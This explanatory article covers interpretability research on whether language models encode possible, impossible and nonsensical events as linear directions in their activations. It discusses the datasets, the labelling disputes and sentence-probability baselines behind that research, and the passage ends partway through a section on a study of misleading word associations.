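# Linear representations of possible, impossible and nonsensical statements in language models

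## What it means for a model to represent possibility

A language model is a neural network that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict what comes next. That text describes ordinary events, rare ones, feats of magic and some plain nonsense, mostly without labels to say which is which. Researchers who study modality in language models want to know whether a model's internal state registers the difference anyway. Four sentences illustrate the problem:

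- Someone chilled a drink using ice.
- Someone chilled a drink using snow.
- Someone chilled a drink using fire.
- Someone chilled a drink using yesterday.

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the central study of the subject, assigns a different modal category (a class of described event) to each of four ways of chilling a drink. Chilling it with ice is *probable*, meaning possible and commonplace in our world. Chilling it with snow is *improbable*, meaning possible but not commonplace. Chilling it with fire is *impossible* because a law of nature rules it out, although the sentence still describes something. Chilling it with yesterday is *inconceivable* because the sentence contains a semantic or conceptual error and so describes no event whose possibility could be assessed.

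The definitions of the four categories rest on different grounds, although the categories look like points on a single scale. Cooling a drink with ice differs from cooling it with snow only in how often it happens, while cooling it with fire is ruled out by the laws of nature and might be possible in a world with different laws. Philosophers treat possibility under natural laws as one kind of modality among several. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality*, a modal claim concerns how things could or must be given some constraints, which may be rules of logic, moral obligations or, as here, natural laws.

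The sentence with "yesterday" would not make sense under any laws of physics, because people can only use something usable, and a past day is not usable. Linguists call this kind of requirement, which a verb places on its arguments, a selectional restriction. Sentences that break one belong with what philosophers call category mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* gives the example "The number two is blue", and notes that it seems odd in a different way from "2 + 2 = 5", which is merely false, and "The ran this", which is ungrammatical. Philosophers and linguists have proposed syntactic, semantic and pragmatic explanations of the oddness. "Inconceivable" therefore has a narrow technical meaning here, rather than meaning outrageous or hard to believe.

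A modal category also differs from a truth value. The statement that someone chilled a drink with snow last Tuesday could be false and still describe a possible event.

A related line of research with a similar name studies the meanings of modal verbs rather than whether events are possible. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) examines "may" and "must". For example, "Alex must be at school" can express an obligation (Alex's parents will not let him skip it) or an inference (his room is empty, so he is probably there). The three larger models tested told the two senses apart more than 90% of the time when a preceding sentence settled the reading. None of the drink sentences contains a modal verb, and a model could interpret "must" perfectly without representing chilling a drink with fire as odd.

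### From a sentence to a vector

The models in question are transformers. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe each revision as an addition: the components of a layer take in a linear function of the token's current vector, compute something from it, and add the result back. They call the running total the residual stream. If $h_t^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$, then

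$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + \text{attention}_t^{(l)} + \text{MLP}_t^{(l)}.$$

From here on, "activation" means the value of that vector at one token and one layer. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head assigns a weight to each token up to the current position, applies a linear transformation to their vectors, and adds the weighted average of the results to the current token's stream. After the last layer, the model converts each token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

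The drink sentences are identical up to "using", and so are their activations, because tokens receive no information from later words. The activations diverge at the last word. The full stop that follows starts from the same embedding, or initial vector, in all four sentences. If its activations differ between the ice sentence and the fire sentence, attention must have carried the difference there from earlier words. This makes the full stop a convenient place to look for a summary of the sentence, and Lepori and colleagues take their activations there.

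An activation with $d$ entries is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. A direction is another vector $v$ in the same space, and the projection of an activation onto it is their dot product:

$$h \cdot v = h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2 + \dots + h_d v_d.$$

The result is a single number for each sentence. For example, in a made-up two-dimensional space with the direction $v = (2, -1)$, an activation of $(3, 1)$ for the ice sentence has a projection of $6 - 1 = 5$, and an activation of $(1, 2)$ for the fire sentence has a projection of $2 - 2 = 0$. The ice sentence therefore lies further along $v$. Only the order and relative spacing of the sentences are meaningful, because doubling $v$ would double every projection.

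Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged axes. If one rotated the whole space and adjusted the matrices that read from it and write to it, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single entry of an activation, such as entry 417, to be meaningful, which is a reason to look for directions instead.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks encode properties of their input as directions, so that an activation's position along the right direction indicates whether, or how strongly, a property is present. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives one formal version, in which a hidden state is a sum of vectors, $h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$, with one vector for each concept the state encodes. For the fire sentence, the sum might include a vector for drinks,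 one for the past tense and perhaps one for impossibility. Early evidence came from word vectors, where the difference between "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between "man" and "woman". The idea also suits the architecture, because each layer takes in a linear function of the stream, so the next layer can pick up a property encoded along a direction in one step.

The linear representation hypothesis is false as a claim about every property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Weakening the hypothesis to cover only some properties makes it almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of them. The survey therefore proposes limiting each claim to a specific model, place in that model,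 property and set of test inputs.

Whether researchers find a property can depend on how they define it. One experiment in the survey used linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the activations) on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. The probes identified which squares held black pieces and which held white with only 62–75% accuracy. When the experimenters relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A failed search for an "impossible" direction might likewise mean only that the experimenters' category differs from the one the model represents.

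### Decodable, general, used

"The model represents impossibility" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

In the weakest sense, a model represents a category if the category is *decodable*, meaning that some simple classifier can recover it from the activations. Lee and colleagues define this formally. A property is linearly represented at a given layer, over a given distribution of inputs, if there exist a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ such that $Wh + b$ predicts the property from the activation $h$ with an expected error below a chosen tolerance. A classifier can meet this standard by detecting something other than the category itself. The inconceivable sentences from which Lepori and colleagues derive their directions use an abstract noun where something concrete is required, as in "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh." A classifier that had only learned to detect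 abstract nouns could separate such sentences from the others very well without detecting nonsense as such.

A *general* representation has to work on sentences that are wrong in different ways. In "The laptop bought the teacher", both nouns are concrete, and the problem is that laptops are not the kind of thing that buys. If a direction found with cakes and sighs also picks out this sentence, it isn't just detecting abstract nouns. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, argue that if a model encodes grammaticality, a direction found with one grammatical phenomenon should carry over to others, but *not* to properties that only tend to accompany grammaticality. The same reasoning applies to modality. A direction for impossibility should extend from sentences that violate physics to sentences that violate biology, such as the test item "Someone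 is about to be born with 2 wings", and it should not simply track how rare the words are. Generality in this sense is a matter of degree, and there is no established threshold for how much transfer is enough.

The strongest claim is that the model *uses* the representation when it produces its output. Decoding cannot establish this, because information can be present in the activations without visibly affecting what the model writes. For example, *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) reports that a classifier applied to the internal states of Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model, scored 76.5% on a test of emphasis in recorded utterances. The instruction-tuned model, given the recording and asked directly, scored 39.2%, less than it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

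The philosophy paper *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) offers four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour (behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances), and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A person navigating with the map uses the information about the streets, but nothing they do depends on the information about the ink. The map therefore does not represent the ink, even though a chemist could learn about it from the paper.

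An experimenter can test whether a model uses a direction by changing the activation along it and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Lepori and colleagues take seriously the worry that their directions might be epiphenomenal, meaning present in the model but without influence on its behaviour. They describe their intervention experiments as preliminary.

Whether a direction is general is also a separate question from whether the model uses it. A direction might track inconceivability across every kind of sentence without the model using it, or a model might rely heavily on a crude detector of abstract nouns. This distinction is easy to miss in the literature because authors apply the word "represent" at every level. In the emphasis paper, it explicitly means only that a linear classifier can recover the information, while Yetman's four conditions are far more demanding.

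### A feature of its own, or a by-product of probability

Any language model already supplies a number that might separate the four drink sentences. It assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and the logarithms of these add up to a score for the whole sentence:

$$\log P(\text{sentence}) = \sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

If "fire" is a less expected ending than "ice", the model gives the fire sentence a lower probability. In some sense it then distinguishes the two sentences, even without an internal feature that represents possibility. Lepori and colleagues set out to learn whether modal categories are coherent features inside the model or exist only implicitly in its probability estimates, which earlier studies had found to be an unreliable guide.

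It is hard to tell whether a direction represents possibility or only sentence probability, because many other things also affect probability. Li and Kim list word frequency, sentence length, plausibility and world knowledge among them. They face the same difficulty with grammaticality, where the dispute goes back to Noam Chomsky's 1957 argument that grammaticality and probability are independent. A model is trained to assign higher probability to its training text, so a sceptic can always suspect that a direction that appears to encode grammar or possibility only reflects how improbable the words were under the model. Answering the sceptic requires showing that the direction sorts sentences correctly when their probabilities sort them wrongly.

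The question has practical importance too. People increasingly use language models as sources of fact in fields such as law and medicine, but the internet is a poor sample of reality. Lepori and colleagues note that it overrepresents unlikely events and contains innumerable pages about invented worlds. A model that answers questions about the real world needs some way to tell it apart from invented ones. A model writing a fantasy story needs the same distinction so that it can depart from reality deliberately.

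The other reason concerns what models encode about the world. Psychologists have long used judgements of possibility to study people's informal theories of physics. In research by John McCoy and Tomer Ullman that Lepori and colleagues cite, people tended to rate a magic spell as harder the more it violated those theories. For example, they rated conjuring a frog out of nothing as harder than teleporting one. Directions inside a model might allow a similar study of what it has absorbed from text. In Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, Lepori describes the findings as some evidence that models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". This is a stronger claim than that the categories are separable. It requires a model to classify chilling a drink with fire as impossible because of something it has encoded about heat, but a model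 could classify the sentence correctly merely because "fire" seldom appears in sentences about cold drinks.

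## Choosing and labelling the sentences

If the possible sentences came from newspapers and the impossible ones from fantasy novels, some direction in a model's activations would almost certainly separate the two groups, but it could easily represent dragons or newspaper style. Minimal pairs help avoid this. "Someone chilled a drink using ice" and "Someone chilled a drink using fire" have the same subject, verb, object, tense and construction, so subtracting one activation from the other should cancel most of what the model encodes about those features. The difference in category remains, along with everything else that distinguishes ice from fire.

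Averaging over many pairs removes some of that remainder. If properties add up in the way the linear representation hypothesis describes, the difference between the activations in the $i$-th pair is

$$d_i = m + c + e_i,$$

where $m$ is the contribution of the modal category, $c$ is the contribution of anything else that changes along with the category in every pair, and $e_i$ comes from the particular words. The average over $n$ pairs is

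$$\bar{d} = m + c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i.$$

If the $e_i$ are unrelated to one another and have a mean of zero, the last term shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it is about an eighth as large with 70 pairs as with one. Adding more sentences of the same design does not reduce $c$.

### Seventy events with four endings

Lepori and colleagues derive their directions from sentences that Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote for *Shades of Zero*. Hu, Sosa and Ullman were studying people as well as models, and wanted to know whether people distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones. Each of their 70 items is an opening with four endings, one for each modal category. The four drink sentences are one item. In another, someone bakes a cake inside a freezer (impossible) or inside a sigh (inconceivable). Each item gives six minimal pairs, one for each pair of categories,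 so the set has 70 minimal pairs for any two categories.

The impossible events violate physical principles, though some only barely. They include lifting a box using foam, drying your hands using a liquid and taking a vacation to the sun. At least three quarters of participants called each of these impossible, although expanding foam might be able to lift a box.

Ideally, every word would appear equally often in every category, so that nobody could tell a sentence's category from its words alone. "Fire" could meet this requirement, because fire is an impossible means of chilling a drink and an ordinary means of boiling water. But "yawn" could not, because almost no physical job is usually done with a yawn. The words in the inconceivable endings therefore rarely appear in the other categories.

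Impossible and inconceivable wordings might also be rarer in text, so a model could separate the categories by how familiar the words are. Hu and colleagues checked this against counts from text corpora. Lepori and colleagues report that frequency is approximately equal across the four categories, which slightly overstates the match. In Hu and colleagues' counts, the endings of the inconceivable sentences are *more* frequent than the others. This rules out the simplest shortcut, which is to treat rarer wordings as less possible. But a direction fitted to the sentences can pick up a frequency difference in either direction, so the counts don't exclude frequency as part of $c$.

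### Two human experiments

In the first experiment, Hu and colleagues asked people to label each event description "probable", "improbable", "impossible" or "nonsense". People readily distinguished impossible events from inconceivable ones. For a follow-up that needed clear cases, the researchers kept only events that at least 75% of participants had put in the expected category, and still had enough for lists of 15 impossible and 15 inconceivable events.

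The second experiment was about likelihood. Participants rated how probable each event was, and the average ratings out of 100 were:

| Category | Mean likelihood rating |
|---|---|
| Probable | 92.2 |
| Improbable | 45.6 |
| Impossible | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | 4.2 |

Likelihood ratings fall by more than 40 points at each of the first two steps, but by only 0.8 at the last, from 5.0 to 4.2. People can't be sorting the sentences just by dividing a single sense of likelihood at three thresholds, because no threshold between 5.0 and 4.2 could produce such reliable sorting. They must be using something that their likelihood ratings don't express.

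The difference between the two categories might still be one of degree. A scale from 0 to 100 has a floor, so someone who thought one event a million times less likely than another would have to put both at the bottom. Surprisal is logarithmic and has no such floor, and language models' surprisal does separate the two categories on average. The difference might instead be one of kind, if people can picture a world in which fire chills drinks and judge that it isn't ours, but can't picture chilling a drink with "yesterday" at all. Hu and colleagues leave the question open.

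In their follow-up, *Making Sense of Nonsense* (2025), Hu, Sosa and Ullman asked for rankings instead of ratings, which can separate events that would all be rated at the bottom of the scale. They had 83 people rank the 15 impossible events from most to least likely, and 66 others rank the 15 inconceivable ones, with instructions to read everything literally. To measure agreement, they repeatedly split the participants into random halves and correlated the halves' average rankings. The correlation was 0.91 for impossible events and 0.79 for inconceivable ones, but only 0.16 for strings of invented words such as "whupting a gleife using a traufe". So people broadly agree that docking a boat using a lesson is likelier than growing flowers inside a sneeze. They do not seem to be ranking the phrases by how well they work as metaphors, because separate ratings of metaphor quality barely correlated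 with the rankings (0.05).

So there are degrees of nonsense, but that doesn't mean nonsense is the far end of the scale of impossibility. Different people ranked the inconceivable and impossible events, so the results don't show whether the highest-ranked inconceivable events would come above or below the lowest-ranked impossible ones. A single ranking of both kinds of event would be more informative.

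### Abstract nouns in the source set

The most serious candidate for $c$ is concreteness, since the inconceivable events all use abstract or non-physical nouns, while the impossible ones use physical things unsuited to the task, such as a freezer for baking a cake. Category and concreteness change together in every pair that has an inconceivable member, so averaging cannot separate them.

The vocabulary is even narrower than the term "abstract nouns" suggests. The 15 inconceivable events in the ranking study end in *lesson*, *texture*, *number*, *language*, *story*, *gasp*, *sigh*, *giggle*, *promise*, *whisper*, *dream*, *mumble*, *yawn*, *groan* and *sneeze*. Eight of these are noises or bodily acts made with the mouth or nose. A direction derived from such sentences could in principle also partly reflect that shared subject matter.

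A direction that performs well within the source set may be detecting nonsense or only certain nouns. Lepori and colleagues take their test sentences from three earlier studies.

### Three sets for testing transfer

The first set varies what makes an event impossible. In *The Development of Modal Intuitions*, Goulding, Khan and colleagues (2024) studied why young children, unlike adults, deny that improbable things can happen. They asked 123 children aged five, seven or nine and 40 adults whether each of 78 ordinary, improbable and impossible events was possible. Some of the impossible events violate biology, such as being born with two wings. Others differ from an ordinary or improbable event by one word, as when someone is about to stay awake for 5 hours, 5 days or 5 years. The three endings are all units of time, so concreteness can't be what separates them. The label for 5 days is uncertain,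 since only 53% of the adults called it possible. Time pressure did not change the judgements of a further 52 adults, which suggests that such judgements depend more on quick intuition than on reflection. The set has no inconceivable events.

The second set contains misleading word associations. *Concurrent use of animacy and event-knowledge during comprehension* (Vega-Mendoza, Pickering and Nieuwland, 2021) has 155 passive sentences whose verbs require an animate agent, meaning a living being that performs the action. Each sentence has five possible endings. The endings for one sentence, which begins "The prescription for the mental disorder was written by the", appear below with the average relatedness and plausibility for each type of ending. Relatedness is a score from latent semantic analysis, which uses the texts in which words occur to estimate how closely they are associated. Plausibility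 ratings run from 1 to 7.

| Ending | Animate? | Relatedness to the context | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| psychiatrist | yes | 0.23 | 6.7 |
| schizophrenic | yes | 0.19 | 2.3 |
| guard | yes | 0.04 | 1.7 |
| pill | no | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| fence | no | 0.04 | 1.0 |

The difficult comparison is between "guard" and "pill". A guard could write a prescription, however unlikely that is, but a pill could not write anything. Pills are much more closely associated with prescriptions than guards are, so a method that relied on association would wrongly rank the pill sentence as more possible. Both nouns are concrete, so a method that only detected abstract nouns could not distinguish them.

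The strength of the term "improbable" also varies between sets. A rating of 1.7 is only about 12% of the way up the scale, whereas the improbable events in the source set averaged 45.6 out of 100. The comparison is rough because the questions and participants were different, but a guard who writes psychiatric prescriptions is clearly a more outlandish idea than a drink chilled with snow. In Vega-Mendoza and colleagues' first experiment, 40 readers judged whether each sentence was plausible or implausible. They rejected sentences of the "guard" type 91% of the time and those of the "pill" type 93% of the time, which was not a significant difference. A method that separates the two types is therefore making a distinction that does not show up when people are simply asked whether a sentence is plausible.

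The third set, from *Event Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023), includes pairs of sentences that use the same words but exchange the roles of the two participants. In 128 items one participant is animate and the other is not, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In another 129 both are animate, and the exchange describes an unlikely but possible event, such as a boy tutoring his nanny. A smaller collection of 38 items also exchanges roles, for example by having criminals arrest police officers. Another 395 items replace a word instead, so that an actor wins either an award or a battle.

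The two sentences in a role-reversal pair contain the same words, so measures of how rare or abstract those words are cannot distinguish them. But a method could still separate them by whether the last noun is animate, which a model may well encode. In the active sentences about a teacher and a laptop, the sensible version ends with the inanimate noun and the odd version with the animate one. Kauf and colleagues also wrote passive versions, which reverse this pattern. For example, "The laptop was bought by the teacher" is sensible and ends with the animate noun. A method that succeeds on both active and passive sentences must therefore be sensitive to who did what to whom.

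Human ratings support the distinction in these pairs, but they are somewhat less independent evidence than they appear. Kauf and colleagues recruited 966 people to rate the main set and analysed data from 658. One condition for inclusion was rating the sensible versions of the animate–inanimate items at least one point higher on a seven-point scale than the reversed versions. This is a reasonable way to remove people who aren't paying attention, but it also removes anyone who sincerely saw little difference.

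The first of the three sets has impossible events but no inconceivable ones, and under Lepori and colleagues' labels the other two have inconceivable events but no impossible ones. The direction that is supposed to separate the two types is therefore never tested on new pairs that contrast them. Only the source set contains both types, and there the distinction coincides exactly with the one between physical things and abstract nouns.

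### Impossible or inconceivable?

The researchers who wrote the sentences labelled them differently from Lepori and colleagues. Kauf and colleagues describe the laptop that buys a teacher as *impossible*, "in the absence of contextual information". Vega-Mendoza and colleagues also use "impossible" for a pill writing a prescription. They adapted their design from Paczynski and Kuperberg (2012), who attributed one of the brain responses to such sentences to "propositional impossibility". The usage is common in research on reading. For example, *Effects of world knowledge on the prediction of upcoming verbs* describes an earlier eye-tracking experiment in which a man uses a photo to blackmail some spaghetti in the "impossible" sentence.

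| Sentence | What is wrong | Label from its own authors | Label in Lepori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone baked a cake inside a freezer | physics | impossible | impossible |
| Someone baked a cake inside a sigh | abstract noun | inconceivable | inconceivable |
| Someone is about to be born with 2 wings | biology | impossible | impossible |
| The prescription was written by the pill | inanimate agent | impossible | inconceivable |
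| The laptop bought the teacher | inanimate agent | impossible | inconceivable |

Lepori and colleagues are not entirely consistent in their labels. In their main text, they give scientific research funded by a microscope as an example of an inconceivable event, but in an appendix they call the same sentence impossible.

Category mistakes have no agreed definition, and the rival explanations of their oddness support different labels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most popular view has been that they are grammatical but meaningless. If so, "The laptop bought the teacher" describes no event that could be called impossible, and a separate category is the right choice. But some philosophers have always resisted this view, which W. V. Quine dismissed as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". If the sentence is meaningful but bound to be false, it does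 describe an event, and "impossible" is a suitable label. On a third account, the sentence presupposes something false, namely that laptops are the kind of thing that can buy, much as "The king of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king.

Context makes the boundary harder to draw. The encyclopedia's example, "The priest is pregnant", sounds like a category mistake only to people who assume that all priests are male. A children's film could easily feature a laptop with a bank account, though it is much harder to imagine one in which someone bakes a cake inside a sigh. If such a film counts as a world with different laws, the laptop sentence meets Lepori and colleagues' own definition of an impossible event.

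Noam Chomsky's 1965 theory of selectional restrictions suggests one way to describe the difference. It marks each noun with features, so that "boy" is animate and not abstract, while "sincerity" is abstract and not animate. Each verb specifies the features it requires. A laptop is neither animate nor abstract, so it fails the requirement for a buyer, but it is still a physical object, as a teacher is. A sigh fails the more basic requirement of being a physical thing, which is the one the source set is built around. These are violations of different selectional restrictions, and restrictions can be far more specific than either. Hebrew, for example, has a verb for putting on socks, and using it for gloves is a category mistake. A model or a person may not treat all three violations as the same kind of thing.

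People seem to treat some of these violations as worse than others. In another part of Hu and colleagues' follow-up, 40 people classified statements as "total nonsense" or "not total nonsense". They chose "total nonsense" for 4% of sensible statements and 68% of statements that confused neighbouring types of thing, such as a shirt being surprised by a news article. For two groups of statements that confused more distant types, such as the number 13 writing a play, they chose it 84% and 89% of the time. The neighbouring confusions include the animacy violations of the transfer sets, so roughly a third of responses to sentences of this general sort conflicted with the label "inconceivable". However, participants had no "impossible" option, so it is unclear whether people who chose "not total nonsense" thought the events impossible or had found some way of making sense of them.

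Brain recordings have not settled whether violations of selectional restrictions differ in kind from other implausible sentences. Paczynski and Kuperberg measured the N400, an electrical response to a word that is smaller when the word is easier to process in its context. Association with the context reduced the N400 for implausible animate nouns but not for inanimate ones, as though readers checked animacy first and stopped if the noun failed. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues repeated the experiment with changes and found that association reduced the N400 for both kinds of noun, with substantial evidence against the earlier pattern. This fits the view that readers use animacy and general knowledge together, and that "pill" is worse than "guard" because it is less plausible.

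The labels matter when comparing studies. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models do not reliably distinguish impossible events from improbable ones. Its impossible sentences are animacy violations. Lepori and colleagues use some of the same sentences but label such events *inconceivable*, so the finding provides little evidence about whether a model knows that fire doesn't chill drinks.

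The choice of label also determines which direction a researcher applies. A researcher who followed Kauf and colleagues would test the laptop sentence with the direction that separates probable from impossible events. That direction is derived from sentences that violate physics, so the researcher might count a poor result as a failure to generalise. Lepori and colleagues test the laptop sentence with the direction that separates probable from inconceivable events, which is derived from sentences about sighs and yawns. Researchers using the same sentences and model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model represents impossibility.

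## Measuring what sentence probability already separates

A direction inside a model adds little if the model's output probabilities already sort the same sentences correctly. Researchers find out how well the probabilities do by scoring minimal pairs. They add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each sentence, compare the two totals, and count the pair as correct if the more possible sentence has the higher total. Accuracy is the share of the $N$ pairs that come out correct:

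$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\log P(s_i^{+}) > \log P(s_i^{-})\right].$$

Here $s_i^{+}$ is the more possible sentence of the $i$-th pair, $s_i^{-}$ is the less possible one, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Guessing gives 50%. Lepori and colleagues use this score as the main baseline for their directions. They expect probable sentences to have the highest probability, followed by improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones. The method doesn't require asking the model a question, so it works on base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

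If two sentences differ only in their last word, most of the sum cancels. The shared words have the same context in both sentences and therefore the same log-probabilities. With $c$ for the shared opening and $w^{+}$ and $w^{-}$ for the two endings, what remains is

$$\log\frac{p(w^{+}\mid c)}{p(w^{-}\mid c)} + \log\frac{p(\text{full stop}\mid c, w^{+})}{p(\text{full stop}\mid c, w^{-})}.$$

For the drink sentences, the first term depends on whether the model gives "ice" or "fire" the higher probability after "Someone chilled a drink using". The second term corrects for how likely the sentence is to end after that word. This correction matters because, as Hu and colleagues point out, "washing your hair with applause" becomes an ordinary event if the sentence goes on to mention a speaker playing in the bathroom.

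### What else moves the number

That formula has no term for possibility. A common word usually has a higher probability than a rare one. A word that the model splits into several tokens tends to have a lower total log probability, because each token adds a negative number. A word associated with the topic has a higher probability than an unrelated one, whether or not it makes sense in the sentence.

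Kauf and colleagues measured how much a model's score for a sentence depends on the choice of words. When they swapped the two participants in sentences like "The teacher bought the laptop", people's plausibility ratings of the two versions were negatively correlated (−0.29), as expected when one version is sensible and the other is not. The models' scores for the two versions were strongly positively correlated, between 0.57 and 0.95 depending on the model and type of sentence, so most of a sentence's score came from its words and not from who did what to whom. Replacing the words with near-synonyms, as in "The instructor purchased the computer", hardly changed the human ratings (a correlation of 0.90) but changed the models' scores considerably (correlations of 0.27 to 0.56).

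Comparing sentences within pairs removes some of this variation. Without pairs, sentence probability is nearly useless for judging whether an event is possible. Lepori and colleagues fitted a regression that used sentence probabilities from Google's Gemma-2-9B to predict the share of adults who call an event possible. It predicted 70% for cleaning a car and 57% for cleaning a cloud, but the actual figures were 100% and 5%.

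Pairs work less well for possibility than for grammar, though. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats a sentence's probability as depending partly on its message, meaning what the speaker wants to convey, and partly on whether the sentence is grammatical. A good grammatical pair expresses roughly the same message correctly and incorrectly, so the probability of the message cancels. It doesn't cancel in a modal pair, because changing the modal category changes the message. Chilling a drink with ice is a different message from chilling it with fire, so whatever makes people more likely to write about one than the other still affects the comparison.

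### Laptops, nannies and an early probe

Kauf and colleagues applied the method to five models released between 2018 and 2023, using 1,215 pairs (they counted active and passive versions separately). BERT and RoBERTa, two of the five, predict hidden words from the context on both sides, so for these the researchers used a variant of the score that hides each word in turn. The results for active sentences were:

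| Example pair | People | Models, range | Models, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | 100% | 93–98% | 96% |
| The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | 99% | 86–93% | 89% |
| The cop is arresting the criminal / The criminal is arresting the cop | 100% | 79–89% | 85% |
| The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | 95% | 74–84% | 78% |

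Only the laptop pairs contain animacy violations. The implausible sentences in the other rows are mostly just unlikely. The actor pairs also include inanimate objects, such as awards and battles, so the presence of an inanimate object doesn't explain why the laptop pairs are easy. People sorted all 38 police pairs correctly and the models did not, which suggests that unclear labels don't explain why unlikely events are hard, though the sample is small.

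The high score on laptops is less impressive than it looks, because a much simpler program scored 90% on the same pairs. That program uses word co-occurrences to estimate how well a noun fits a role, and it performed at chance on the nanny pairs. Text contains plenty of evidence that teachers buy things and laptops don't. It is harder to learn from text that boys seldom tutor nannies, because people write about unusual events more often than their rarity would suggest.

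Kauf and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the models' activations at each layer to tell plausible sentences from implausible ones, keeping the two versions of each sentence together in either the training or the test data. For the laptop sentences, accuracy in the late layers matched that of classifiers trained on human ratings, which the researchers treated as a ceiling. For the nanny sentences, accuracy rose above chance in later layers but mostly stayed below that ceiling. They concluded that plausibility is one of the dimensions that organise the models' internal representations.

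Those classifiers lost accuracy on nanny sentences when they were trained on laptop sentences. Classifiers trained only on active sentences did much worse on passive ones, scoring below chance in early layers, as expected if they had partly learned to detect whether the last noun was animate. Training on both active and passive sentences solved this problem. The activations therefore contained some information about plausibility that did not depend on the construction, but a classifier could easily learn something else.

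### Four categories, separated on average

The laptop and nanny pairs always include one plausible sentence, so they can't show whether probability separates two kinds of implausible event. In their third experiment, Hu and colleagues measured surprisal for all four endings of each of their 70 items, and for a fifth, ungrammatical ending ("chilling a drink using onto"). They tested five neural models, from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Llama-3 70B (70 billion), and, for comparison, a model that only counts word sequences in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens. They averaged surprisal over the tokens of each ending so that longer endings would not get higher surprisal just for being longer.

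In every neural model, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable, and was highest for ungrammatical endings. The table gives the size of each step for three of the models, adjusted for how often each ending occurs in the corpus.

| Step | Counting model | GPT-2 | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable to improbable | 0.38 | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| Improbable to impossible | 0.10 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
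| Impossible to inconceivable | 0.39 | 1.51 | 1.30 |
| Inconceivable to ungrammatical | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.95 |

All the steps were statistically significant in the neural models, but only the last was in the counting model, and barely. The neural models must therefore have learned more than which word sequences are common. They separated impossible from inconceivable statements even though people rated the two categories almost equally likely. A sceptic could argue that there is no need to look for a separate internal feature, since a language model's ordinary output already contains the distinction.

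In all of the models, more frequent endings had higher surprisal once category was taken into account, the reverse of the usual effect. This may be because surprisal was averaged over tokens. In an ending such as "a boulder", the easily predicted "a" lowers the average, while a single word such as "yesterday" has no such token and is probably also a more frequent string. If so, the adjustment for frequency also partly corrects for the form of the ending.

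A category also has no fixed place on the surprisal scale. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) uses "impossible" to mean ungrammatical. It compares 50 ordinary sentences with altered versions in eight models. For a sentence about craving a glass of cold water, the altered endings included "water cold" (ungrammatical), "cold tears" (odd, but possible to drink) and "cold laptops" (which violates a selectional restriction). Endings like "cold laptops" raised surprisal more than ungrammatical endings in all eight models, the reverse of the order Hu and colleagues found. Endings like "cold tears" were statistically indistinguishable from ungrammatical ones in seven models.

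The two studies probably disagree because their test sentences break grammar in different ways. "Water cold" contains the expected words in the wrong order, while "onto" is the wrong part of speech and is unrelated to drinks. High surprisal shows that a sentence is unexpected but doesn't show why.

### A parking ticket from a brake

Michaelov and colleagues tested language models on pairs of sentences in which the impossible ending is more closely associated with the context than the possible one. For example, a sentence might begin "The car was given a parking ticket by the" and end with either "explorer" or "brake". An explorer could conceivably hand out a parking ticket and a brake could not, but brakes are parts of cars, while explorers have no particular connection with cars or parking. If this association leads the model to give "brake" a higher probability than "explorer", the pair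 counts as wrong.

The researchers took their English sentences from the Vega-Mendoza set, which has five endings per sentence. The endings vary in whether the event is possible, whether it is typical, and whether the last word is related to the context. These properties aren't fully independent, because impossible events are never typical and the set has no typical ending that is unrelated to its context. The researchers also used Mandarin sentences in which the verb changes, such as a student solving, hanging, baffling or restraining a maths problem.

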